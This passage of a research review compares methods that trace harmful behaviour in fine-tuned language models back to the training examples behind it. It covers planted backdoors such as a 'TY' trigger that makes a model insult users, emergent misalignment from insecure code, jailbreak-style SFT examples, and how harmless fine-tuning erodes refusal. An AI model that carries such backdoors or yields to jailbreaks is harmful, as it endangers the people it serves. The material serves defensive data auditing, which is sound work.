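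If two of ten training examples are harmful and a method ranks them first and fourth, the first outranks all eight clean examples and the other outranks six. That puts 14 of the 16 pairs of harmful and clean examples in the right order, so the AUC is 0.875. The precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/4 at the fourth, which average to an auPRC of 0.75. A random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5 whatever the share of harmful examples in the data, but its auPRC is close to that share.

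AUC can be misleading when harmful examples are rare. If a method ranks ten harmful examples immediately after 90 of 10,000 clean ones, its AUC is 0.991 but its auPRC is only 0.06. A developer who deleted the top 100 would remove nine clean examples for every harmful one. Reddy and colleagues report an AUC of up to 0.865 for matching insecure-code examples to later harmful behaviour, which is therefore not comparable with the auPRC figures below.

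### Gradients of activations

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA. The same group's earlier tests on chat models favoured RepSim over gradients. The planted examples clearly mattered as a set, since Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.53% of 1,000 new harmful requests after training on clean data and to 100% after training on the mixture.

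Representation gradient tracing (RepT) uses gradients of activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer and position. An activation gradient describes how to change these numbers at one layer and one position to make a training response more probable, with the weights held fixed. It is much smaller than a parameter gradient, so it is easier to store. However, training can only change the weights, and RepT leaves out the Jacobian that relates changes in the weights to changes in the activations.

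For each example, RepT joins the activation at the last prompt token and the activation gradient at the first response token into one long vector. It scores a training example against a test example by the cosine between their vectors, which in effect adds the dot product of the activations to the dot product of the gradients. By contrast, for one layer and one position, the dot product of two parameter gradients is the dot product of the incoming activations multiplied by the dot product of the gradients at the layer's output. Because RepT adds the two dot products, two examples with similar prompts can get a high score even if their gradients are unrelated.

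Li and colleagues compared RepT with seven methods based on parameter gradients, including LoGRA (the projection method that LoRIF builds on) and RapidIn (which compresses gradients by shuffling and projecting them). The figures are auPRCs, and a random ranking would score about 0.05.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard influence function | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.222 |
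| DataInf | 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.140 |
| TracIn | 0.117 | 0.261 | 0.172 |
| TracIn, normalised | 0.332 | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| RapidIn | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| LoGRA | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| LESS | 0.591 | 0.728 | 0.642 |
| RepT | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

LESS, the best of the parameter-gradient methods, ranked some harmful examples near the top but missed most of them. On Llama-2, 90.4% of its top ten were harmful but only 24.0% of its top 250. Deleting those 250 would leave 190 of the planted examples in the data, whereas deleting RepT's top 250 would leave three. The size of the gap between LESS and RepT is uncertain, because a separate efficiency comparison in the same paper reports a precision at 100 of 0.851 for LESS on Llama-2, twice the 0.425 in the main results.

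Li and colleagues blame the poor results on the bias towards short responses. This explains part of the problem, because normalising the gradients helped TracIn on all three models. But in another experiment, where they planted statements that replaced silver with sodium, normalising lowered TracIn's auPRC on Llama-2 from 0.550 to 0.354.

Another test used a planted backdoor, in which the prefix "TY" makes the model insult the user. Every parameter-gradient method had an auPRC below 0.12, while RepT scored 1.000. RepT probably benefits from using the model's state at the end of the prompt, where the prefix still has an effect.

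The near-perfect scores are weak evidence that RepT measures influence. One planted prompt asks for a program to stalk and harass people, while a typical clean one asks for three tips for staying healthy. Half of RepT's vector is an activation, and Cao and colleagues found that activations alone can separate harmful from harmless requests. RepT could therefore recover the labels without any information about how each example affects the model.

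### Clean data that resembles the harmful data

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *DATE-LM*. They added between 66 and 97 unsafe examples from one source (ToxicChat, XSTest-response or JailbreakBench) to 10,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot dialogues, so less than 1% of the data was unsafe. They then scored each training example against 10 to 30 unsafe examples kept out of training and averaged the results.

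A second version of the test adds 66 to 121 refusals of toxic requests to the clean data. These resemble the unsafe examples in topic but contain safe answers, as a real model's safety data would. The table gives the mean auPRC over the three sources. Wildguard and Llama Guard 3 are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and use no gradients from the model under study.

| Method | Without added refusals | With added refusals |
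|---|---|---|
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| RepSim, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient dot product, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| EK-FAC, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The added refusals hardly affected the two classifiers, but all the attribution methods got much worse because they ranked many refusals as unsafe. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to similarity of style. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would lose some of the text that trains the model to refuse. Contrastive scores like those of Coalson and colleagues might reduce the confusion by subtracting the gradient for refusals, but *DATE-LM* does not test them.

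The averages also hide large differences between the sources. Without added refusals, LESS and EK-FAC both scored 1.000 on JailbreakBench with Llama-3.2-1B, but only 0.294 and 0.264 on ToxicChat. Jiao and colleagues suspect that JailbreakBench's regular format made its examples easy to find. A perfect score on one planted dataset may therefore reflect its formatting.

The results depend just as heavily on the test answers. Jiao and colleagues normally took these from the unsafe datasets. When they used unsafe answers written by Pythia-1B instead, the auPRC of LESS on XSTest-response fell from 0.724 to 0.006, which is no better than chance. This is a serious problem in practice because an investigation usually starts from something the model wrote.

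Wildguard's results suggest that reading the data is enough to find most planted examples of this type. Planted-data tests are therefore least informative about harmful training data that looks harmless, which is where gradients would be most useful. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned versions of Alpaca that can survive defences applied to the data. Mixing in clean data can weaken the attack, but the defender needs enough data they already trust.

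### Removing the highest-ranked examples

Identifying the examples labelled harmful doesn't measure their effect on the model, so Jiao and colleagues also retrained models without the 30 highest-ranked examples. GPT-4o rated the new models' responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the attack success rate. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B without the added refusals.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
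|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and unsafe examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| 30 removed by RepSim | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| 30 removed by Wildguard | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| 30 removed by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Clean examples only | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

RepSim detected the unsafe examples for this model almost perfectly, but removing the examples selected with LESS produced safer models. Removing them led to a lower attack success rate than using RepSim, Wildguard or a third detector in all nine combinations of three models and three sources. This is some evidence that gradients contain information about an example's effect that its label lacks.

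The individual figures are noisy. Removing 30 examples chosen by LESS gave a lower rate on ToxicChat than removing all 97 unsafe ones, and removing those chosen by RepSim raised the rate on JailbreakBench by 14 points. Both results are hard to explain as effects of the data. The averages are over five rounds of responses, not repeated training runs, and the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 10 to 30 requests. The comparison also lacks a control in which randomly chosen examples are removed.

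A test on facts produced a similar mismatch. With Llama-3.1-8B, the word-matching method BM25 placed 86.6% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS placed 3.6% there. But after retraining without LESS's top ten examples, the model gave the right fact 29.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% without BM25's top ten, so the examples that state a fact most plainly were not the ones the model depended on most.

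The gradient methods required a lot of computation. For Llama-3.2-1B, LESS took 2.5 hours on one A6000 graphics processor and EK-FAC took 12, compared with about 4 for training the model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, LESS took 9 hours, compared with about 24 for training. EK-FAC needed too much memory and computation to run on that model in this setup.

### Replacing the test answer with a direction

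An influence score computed from one answer favours training text that helps predict the words of that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon on the black market, but it also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Standard influence functions traced this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

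Kowal and colleagues instead measure the behaviour inside the model. They choose a vector v that represents a concept, such as "evil", in the activation space of one layer. They measure the behaviour as the dot product v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's activation at that layer on a test text x. In the influence score −b · H⁻¹g, b becomes the gradient of v · a(x) with respect to the parameters. The rest of the calculation, including EK-FAC, stays the same. For the revenge question, Concept Influence traced the answer to text about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

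They also derive cheaper scores from this one, which shows how gradient methods relate to simple comparisons of activations:

1. Replacing H with the identity matrix removes the curvature correction.
2. The score is then −v · M∇L, where ∇L is the training text's activation gradient and M is the product of two Jacobians. M describes how a weight update from the training text changes activations on the test text. Ignoring M leaves −v · ∇L.
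3. Replacing −∇L with the difference between the activations on the training response and on the model's own response to the same prompt gives the "projection difference".
4. Dropping the model's own response gives the "vector filter", which is just v · a for the training text.

Each step loses information about the effect of training. The vector filter gives a text a high score if the model represents it as evil, even if the model would already have written the same thing and would learn nothing from it. But the filter is faster. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while the projection difference took 142 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, about the same as a standard influence function. The times for Concept Influence and the standard influence function exclude the initial work of estimating the curvature.

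#### Emergent misalignment

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school maths. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, retrained the models without the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ones, and had a language model rate the retrained models' responses for evil and sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100.

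Removing high-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. The scores that need less compute were competitive on opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations are probably a poor guide to its effect on the model's character. The ranking of methods also varied by trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference worked best on opinions and medical advice.

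These experiments go beyond recovering labels because they include retraining, and they suggest that examples with the same label have different effects. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the whole insecure-code dataset, but Kowal and colleagues report about 10 after training on a small high-scoring subset. Part of this rise may come from leaving out the harmless half of the data. A fairer comparison would use a same-sized random sample of insecure examples.

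The selection also had an advantage over one a developer would make in practice. Kowal and colleagues computed the gradient-based scores from the fine-tuned model's most evil responses to the evaluation questions, so the high-scoring examples may matter more for those questions than for others.

A smaller experiment tested whether planted examples could be found without knowing what the harmful behaviour was. A 33-million-parameter story-writing model was trained to produce malicious text after a trigger, and its internal features were compared with those of the original model. Concept Influence scores for the new features had an auPRC of 0.946, against 0.5 for chance. This is encouraging for audits in which the harmful behaviour is unknown, although half the examples contained the trigger and the model was tiny.

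### Data without planted examples

Kowal and colleagues then used OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% is toxic. Fine-tuning the base model Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67, and raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same MTBench score, with an evil score of 0.8.

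So the method that needed the least compute did best on the most realistic data. Concept Influence was slightly worse than standard influence functions on very small subsets, within the margin of error, and better once the subset exceeded 10% of the data. But the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data, so a model trained on a random 5% would probably also have scored below 2.3. All the scores are close to the bottom of the scale, and a model with a low evil score may still comply with harmful requests.

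Li and colleagues (a different group from RepT's), who developed LoRIF, audited the SFT data of OLMo-3-7B. They searched for training examples that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many queries but that RepSim did not retrieve. One prominent result was a jailbreak-style conversation in which the user asks for a monologue attacking LGBTQ+ people, framed as a neutral record of a fictional future. The assistant reasons about the safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and then writes the monologue.

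The queries that led to this example included a request to write about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal question about negligence, but no jailbreaks. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and complying. They propose replacing such responses with refusals and testing the model again.

A broader test of the methods measured how much the probability of the query's response rose after the model was trained for one more step on the examples each method retrieved. The average rise was 0.144% for RepSim, 0.546% for LoGRA and 0.986% for LoRIF. A language model nevertheless rated RepSim's top examples as more relevant to the queries than LoGRA's. So the examples that look most relevant are often not the ones that would raise the response's probability most.

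This measure favours gradient methods because gradients are best at predicting the effect of one training step. It also involves training a finished model on added text, and Li and colleagues did not remove the jailbreak example and retrain. An example can rank first for many unrelated queries just because its gradient is large. RepSim missed this conversation, but a safety classifier or a person reading the data would probably have flagged it because the request is openly hateful.

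### Labels for tokens

Nearly all these tests label whole examples, so a high auPRC doesn't show which tokens in an example are responsible. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) reports that harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones in long unsafe responses, which made detection less precise even when the goal was only to rank whole examples.

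RepT can score individual training tokens. It scales the activation gradient of every response token to the same length, sums the scaled gradients over the test response, and takes the dot product of that sum with each training token's scaled gradient. This needs only one backward pass per example. Because the scaling discards gradient size, a token the model already predicts well can score as highly as one it predicts poorly.

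Li and colleagues illustrate the token scores with their planted errors about silver. When the model wrongly gave "Na" as the element with atomic number 47, the highest-scoring token in two training responses was also "Na", which a text search would have found too. The researchers knew which word they had replaced, so they could have measured how often the method found it, but they present only this example.

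Refusals have no such replaced word. In a training response such as "I can't help with that", every token belongs to the refusal, so the label cannot show whether the model learned to refuse from "I", from "can't" or from the whole sentence.

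## Retraining experiments on harmless-looking data and jailbreak resistance

When researchers plant harmful examples in a dataset, they can count how many a score identifies. Harmless-looking data has no labels to check against, so they have to test the scores by retraining models. He et al. (2024) did this with sets of 100 examples, and much of the later work either builds on their result or disputes its explanation.

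### One hundred harmless examples

He et al. searched Alpaca and a similar public dataset, Dolly, after using keywords to remove harmful entries and refusals. Their contrastive gradient score measures how closely an example's gradient matches the average gradient of ten harmful answers, then subtracts its match with safe answers to the same requests. A second score compares the model's activations on the example and on the harmful answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples and tested it on 520 harmful requests. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 0% before fine-tuning. The table shows averages over five seeds.

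| Data used for fine-tuning | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.8%, so the harmless examples chosen from Alpaca did about as much damage. The paper's headline figure, a rise from 13% to 71%, comes from the activation score, which needs much less compute than the gradient score. The gradient score did better than the activation score on Dolly and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. On GSM8K, the activation score got the order backwards, with an ASR of 18.3% for the 100 examples it ranked as most dangerous and 47.3% for the 100 it ranked as safest. The gradient score ranked the examples correctly, with 53.4% for its most dangerous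 100 and 19.4% for its safest 100.

Subtracting the match with safe answers was essential. Without it, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples were slightly more damaging than the 100 highest-ranked (53.1% against 46.6%), and on Dolly the gap was much larger (47.9% against 4.9%). With the subtraction, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave only 3.8%, well below a random choice. The score also depends on which harmful answers serve as the reference. When He and colleagues used hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top 100 from Alpaca gave at most 40.2%.

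The gradients cover only the first ten response tokens. The researchers compared using ten tokens with using five, and the top 100 gave 54.8% and 44.8% respectively, but they report no comparison with whole responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that later tokens are irrelevant.

Examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened other models, but by less. The gap between gradient-chosen and random Alpaca examples was 53.5 percentage points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 33 on its 13-billion-parameter version, 17 on Llama-3-8B and 15 on Gemma-7B. The gaps were smaller on the other models partly because random examples did more damage to them.

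### Lists and mathematics

Many of the selected examples had a recognisable format. Of the top 100 Alpaca examples, 45 asked for a list, and when hate speech was the reference, 32 were mathematics questions or unit conversions. To test whether these formats alone were enough to raise the ASR, He et al. used keywords to pick 100 random list requests and 100 random mathematics questions from Alpaca. Fine-tuning on the list requests gave an ASR of 39.4%, and fine-tuning on the mathematics questions gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of any kind. Selecting mathematics questions by keyword therefore produced most of the effect of selecting examples by gradient.

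They also took 100 random examples and rewrote the responses as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the beginning. The ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is the paper's most informative experiment about cause, because the prompts and most of the response text stayed the same. The result fits the findings that surprising opening tokens have large gradients and that a model's first words largely determine whether it refuses. However, the rewriting also made the 100 responses more alike. Giving them all a different shared opening would have shown whether the effect is specific to lists or occurs with any uniform format.

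How dangerous a format is also depends on the model. Training on 100 random GSM8K examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate to 41.0%, but Cao and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1 model still refused to plan a bank robbery after training on arithmetic word problems.

### Deleting a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues ran an experiment that is more useful to a developer. They scored a full SFT dataset, deleted the highest-scoring examples and trained on the rest.

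Reddy and colleagues' scoring method, SimpleLoRIF, uses LoRIF's compressed gradients but omits the curvature correction and computes gradients only for the model's last four transformer blocks (repeated groups of layers). They chose four blocks by testing how well the scores predicted which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight did little better than four. They argue that they can omit the curvature correction because they only need a ranking, but the correction can change the ranking, so omitting it has to be justified by the retraining results.

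They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy, which took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Each example's score was its similarity to the nearest cluster in a reference set of 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu. The main test was GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string that makes it comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three training seeds.

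| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by an LLM judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by a contrastive gradient score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The paper summarises this as a reduction of "up to 22%" for the three smaller models. That figure is relative, as Qwen's ASR fell by 10.7 percentage points, which is 22% of 47.7%. SafeTulu did better than random removal on all four models, by 15.0, 9.7, 6.7 and 2.7 points. The scores came from a small Qwen model, so they also transferred to other model families and to a larger model.

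SafeTulu also gave the lowest ASR on ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. The reductions there were smaller, between 3.0 and 6.7 points compared with training on all of Tulu 3. Refusal rates on harmless requests stayed within four points of those after training on all of Tulu 3, so the models didn't become safer simply by refusing more. Their scores on knowledge, coding and mathematics changed little.

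The comparison with the LLM judge is weaker than it looks because much of that baseline was probably random removal. The judge rated each example's safety from 0 to 5, and a random draw broke ties at the removal cutoff. This method removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different subsets, covering mathematics, code, tables and science. A random draw among thousands of examples with the same score would produce similarly even rates, though Reddy and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the judge detects only surface content.

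Tests with other removal fractions on Llama 3.2 1B support this reading. The judge worked best when it removed 10% of the data, giving an ASR of 35.0%. Gradient filtering gave 33.7% at that fraction, a difference well within the noise. Gradient filtering worked best at 20%, the fraction used in the main comparison, with an ASR of 30.3%. When each method uses its best fraction, gradient filtering still has the lower ASR, but its advantage is about half of the one in the table. At 40%, the ASR after gradient filtering was 39.0%, slightly worse than with no filtering.

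One likely reason for the reversal is that the filter also removes safety training data. At the 20% level, it already deleted 39.4% of the examples from WildJailbreak and 41.0% of those from WildGuardMix, two sources of safety data in Tulu 3. One deleted example is a plain refusal of a request about trading illegal pornography. SimpleLoRIF has no safe answers to subtract, so a refusal can score highly because it shares a topic with the unsafe answers. SimpleLoRIF still did better than the contrastive score, which Reddy and colleagues modelled on He and colleagues' score. The two filters also differ in other ways, such as the use of clusters, so the comparison doesn't show that subtracting safe answers is a mistake.

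The experiment shows that deleting the selected examples improves resistance to jailbreaks. But the paper doesn't report the models' attack success rates before they were trained on Tulu 3, so we can't tell how much of any damage from fine-tuning the deletion prevents.

### What the deleted examples have in common

Reddy and colleagues looked for words and features that were more common in the deleted examples than in the kept ones, within each subset of Tulu 3. In NuminaMath, where the model solves problems by writing and running code, examples with a Python error message were 1.71 times as common in the deleted data as in the kept data. In PersonaHub, the ratio was 1.74 for simple requests to write a Python function and 0.51 for problems with calculus or differential equations. The filter also deleted arithmetic story problems at a higher rate than explicit algebra. They suggest that direct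 answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance.

Reddy and colleagues call these patterns "suggestive rather than established", and the removal rates are another reason for caution. The filter deleted only 7.9% of NuminaMath. It deleted examples with error messages at 1.71 times that rate, or roughly 13%, which is still below the 20% average for Tulu 3. Error messages may therefore make a mathematics example riskier than other mathematics examples without being an important source of risk in the dataset. Reddy and colleagues suggest testing this directly by deleting only the examples with error messages and retraining.

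Other scores pick out different kinds of text. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores examples without gradients. It takes the difference between a model's average activations when it complies with harmful requests and when it refuses them, then measures how far each training example shifts the activations in that direction. Its high-risk examples tend to be open-ended questions with longer answers, whereas He and colleagues found short lists and sums. In SafeTulu, the deleted examples were clearly shorter than the others in only 6 of the 11 main subsets. None of these descriptions is reliable as a general guide to dangerous data.

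### Linking insecure code to broader misbehaviour

Reddy and colleagues also tested SimpleLoRIF on emergent misalignment. They took a Qwen and a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and collected the models' misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. They scored the insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were to those of the misaligned answers. The table gives the AUCs.

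| Model that computes the gradients | Its own misaligned answers | The other model's misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after insecure code | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, after insecure code | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, before insecure code | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Mistral, before insecure code | 0.431 | 0.502 |

Before the fine-tuning on insecure code, the scores were close to chance, so a developer who screened the data in advance would have learned almost nothing from them. Transfer between the models worked in only one direction. With Mistral's answers, the Qwen model gave an AUC of 0.247, so it usually ranked secure code above insecure code.

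The Mistral result is striking because the two kinds of code look so similar. But the fine-tuned models had trained on all the insecure examples and none of the secure ones, so the score may partly reflect whether a model has already learned an example. Insecure examples kept out of training would have been a useful control. Reddy and colleagues also did not retrain these models without the high-scoring examples, so the AUCs don't establish that those examples caused most of the misalignment.

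### The dispute over gradient conflict

These filters assume that some examples push against refusal much more than others. *When Safety Routing Breaks* calls this push gradient conflict and argues that it isn't the main reason refusal collapses. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or for low conflict by one of two methods. It also tested two copies of the model that had received extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on 10,000. The table gives ASRs after fine-tuning, averaged over two seeds.

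| Starting model | Random examples | Low conflict, method 1 | Low conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Refusal collapsed even with the low-conflict sets, so the paper concludes that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but isn't necessary for it. The evidence on severity is fairly good for method 1, where the ASR fell by up to 28.8 points. The paper reports the same trend for method 2, but in the last row of the table the low-conflict set was more harmful than the random one. The paper also states that high-conflict examples break safety to a comparable degree, but the table doesn't include them.

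Neither method is a good test of the conclusion. Method 1 ranks examples by how similar their gradients are to those of harmful answers, and the paper's description doesn't mention subtracting their similarity to safe answers. This ranking failed for He and colleagues, whose 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave 53.1%, almost the same as the figures here. Using a contrastive ranking, they found 100 examples that gave 3.8%.

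Method 2 comes from a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. It scores an example by the squared length of its gradient, adjusted for response length, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. It therefore measures gradient size, not conflict, which may be why its results are less consistent.

The training was also severe. Random examples gave an ASR of 76.2%, while He and colleagues got 13.0% on Llama-2 with the same number of examples, passes over the data and learning rate. The two studies used different models, requests and judges, so these figures aren't directly comparable. But fine-tuning also lowered Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. If 100 ordinary examples can lower the score that much, it isn't surprising that choosing examples carefully failed to protect the model's refusals.

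### A low-rank account of fragile refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* offers another explanation, based on how sensitive refusals are to movement in different directions. It uses the Fisher matrix,

**F = average of g gᵀ**

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to a harmful request. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the model's predictions on harmful requests change by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, measured as a KL divergence. The eigenvalues of F give the sensitivity along each of its main directions. A step along a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 changes the predictions a hundred times as much as an equal step along one with an eigenvalue of 1.

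The matrix is low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. Averaged over the model, the strongest direction accounted for 49.1% of the total for the 64 largest eigenvalues, compared with 27.1% for answers to science questions. On this account, harmless fine-tuning can affect refusal just by moving the model a little along one of the sensitive directions. The formula squares the movement, so a step either way changes the predictions, but the result doesn't show whether refusal becomes weaker or stronger.

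The paper then follows the largest eigenvalue through training:

1. Safety training reduced it by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers.
2. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 for the science questions.
3. In the middle layers, it continued to fall.

The paper concludes that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them, because its last layers, which the paper describes as routing, have changed.

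The eigenvalue changes are weaker evidence than they seem. This version of the Fisher matrix is built from gradients on fixed refusals, and those gradients shrink as refusals become more probable. Safety training would therefore lower the eigenvalues, and losing the refusals would raise them again, whatever the mechanism. This effect doesn't explain why the eigenvalues in the middle and final layers moved in opposite directions, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the sizes of the changes.

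To test the cause directly, the researchers copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the response begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliance. The model computes its first word directly from that activation, so copying it would transfer almost any change in behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that the damage occurred in the last layer.

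Recovery experiments provide better evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This suggests that the model still had most of what it needed to refuse, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless requests remain easy to tell apart inside fine-tuned models. Starting each response with "I'm sorry" also reduced the ASR, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training. However, a refusal opening can make even a base model look safe, so that result is weak evidence of what survived fine-tuning.

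### A risk score based on parameter drift

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on harmless data and tracked how far the parameters moved along a danger direction and a safety direction over the whole run. They made the danger direction by fine-tuning a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and recording how its parameters changed, and the safety direction from preference training on safe answers.

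In all three models, the parameters moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. In Qwen3-8B, most of the movement came early, while a reward model's safety rating of the responses fell only from about 5 to 4. The rating then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. Refusal seems to weaken sharply only after the parameters have drifted some distance, so a score based on the first training step could miss the point at which an example matters most.

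Their risk score, SQSD, is the alignment of the parameter update that one example would produce with the danger direction, minus its alignment with the safety direction. They normalise the update separately for each weight matrix. This is a form of gradient alignment, but the reference directions come from actual training runs rather than a gradient at one point.

To test SQSD across the whole range of scores, Wang and colleagues divided a dataset into five groups of 1,000 examples by score, fine-tuned a separate model on each, and checked whether the ASR fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on Dolly.

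| Score used for ranking | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Contrastive gradient score | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Gradient size, adjusted for length | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily in 10 of the 12 settings that used the danger direction (two versions of the direction, three models and two datasets). It fell steadily in one of six settings for the contrastive gradient score and in none of six for gradient size. The contrastive score is a version of He and colleagues' score, but it appears to use the whole response rather than the first ten tokens, which could explain part of its failure.

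The reward model, which rates the safety of each example without using gradients, is a stronger baseline. On average, retraining on the group it rated riskiest gave an ASR 43.8 points higher than retraining on the group it rated safest, compared with a gap of 49.9 points for SQSD. It therefore identified much of the most damaging data, although it was worse than SQSD at ordering the examples in between. Alpaca and Dolly may also contain more questionable material than the label "benign" implies.

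Some of SQSD's success comes from choices made after seeing results. The score depends on the checkpoint used to compute the gradients, and the researchers normally chose the one where safety was most sensitive to movement. When that checkpoint's scores didn't predict the damage consistently, they sometimes used another, which they report doing in three of the 12 settings. All three count among the ten successes. Five values would fall in perfect order by chance only once in 120 attempts, so the overall result is still strong, but 10 out of 12 probably overstates how well SQSD would do on new data. The results also have no error bars, and repeated runs of the same fine-tuning can differ by many points.

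Scores from Qwen3-8B ranked the groups correctly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A developer could therefore plausibly score data once with a small model.

Wang and colleagues also looked at why gradient scores favour short answers. Without normalisation, the group that SQSD ranked riskiest averaged 12 tokens per response but produced an ASR of only 13.1%. The first token of a response usually has a high loss, and so does the end marker after a very short answer, because the model predicts more text. A long response averages these two tokens with many lower-loss ones, but in a short response they can produce a high score even if the example does little harm. When the researchers grouped examples by length alone, the shortest responses, about three tokens long, gave the lowest ASR, at 1.8%.

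### Particular examples or fine-tuning as such

The same text can leave refusal nearly intact or severely weaken it, depending on how a developer trains on it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4% when all the parameters were updated, but the ASR was only 2.4% with LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the ASR with LoRA reached 44.8%, so LoRA only delayed the damage. The learning rate also matters. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, lowering it reduced the ASR for the riskiest group from 71.3% to 13.9%.

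*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason why filtering may not be enough. It argues that even if the first updates avoid the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss gradually bends the path of training towards them. The loss of alignment then grows with the fourth power of training time, as one would expect if movement in the sensitive directions grows with the square of time and the damage with the square of the movement. Doubling the length of training would then multiply the damage by 16. A score computed before training reflects only the start of the path, so it can miss this later drift.

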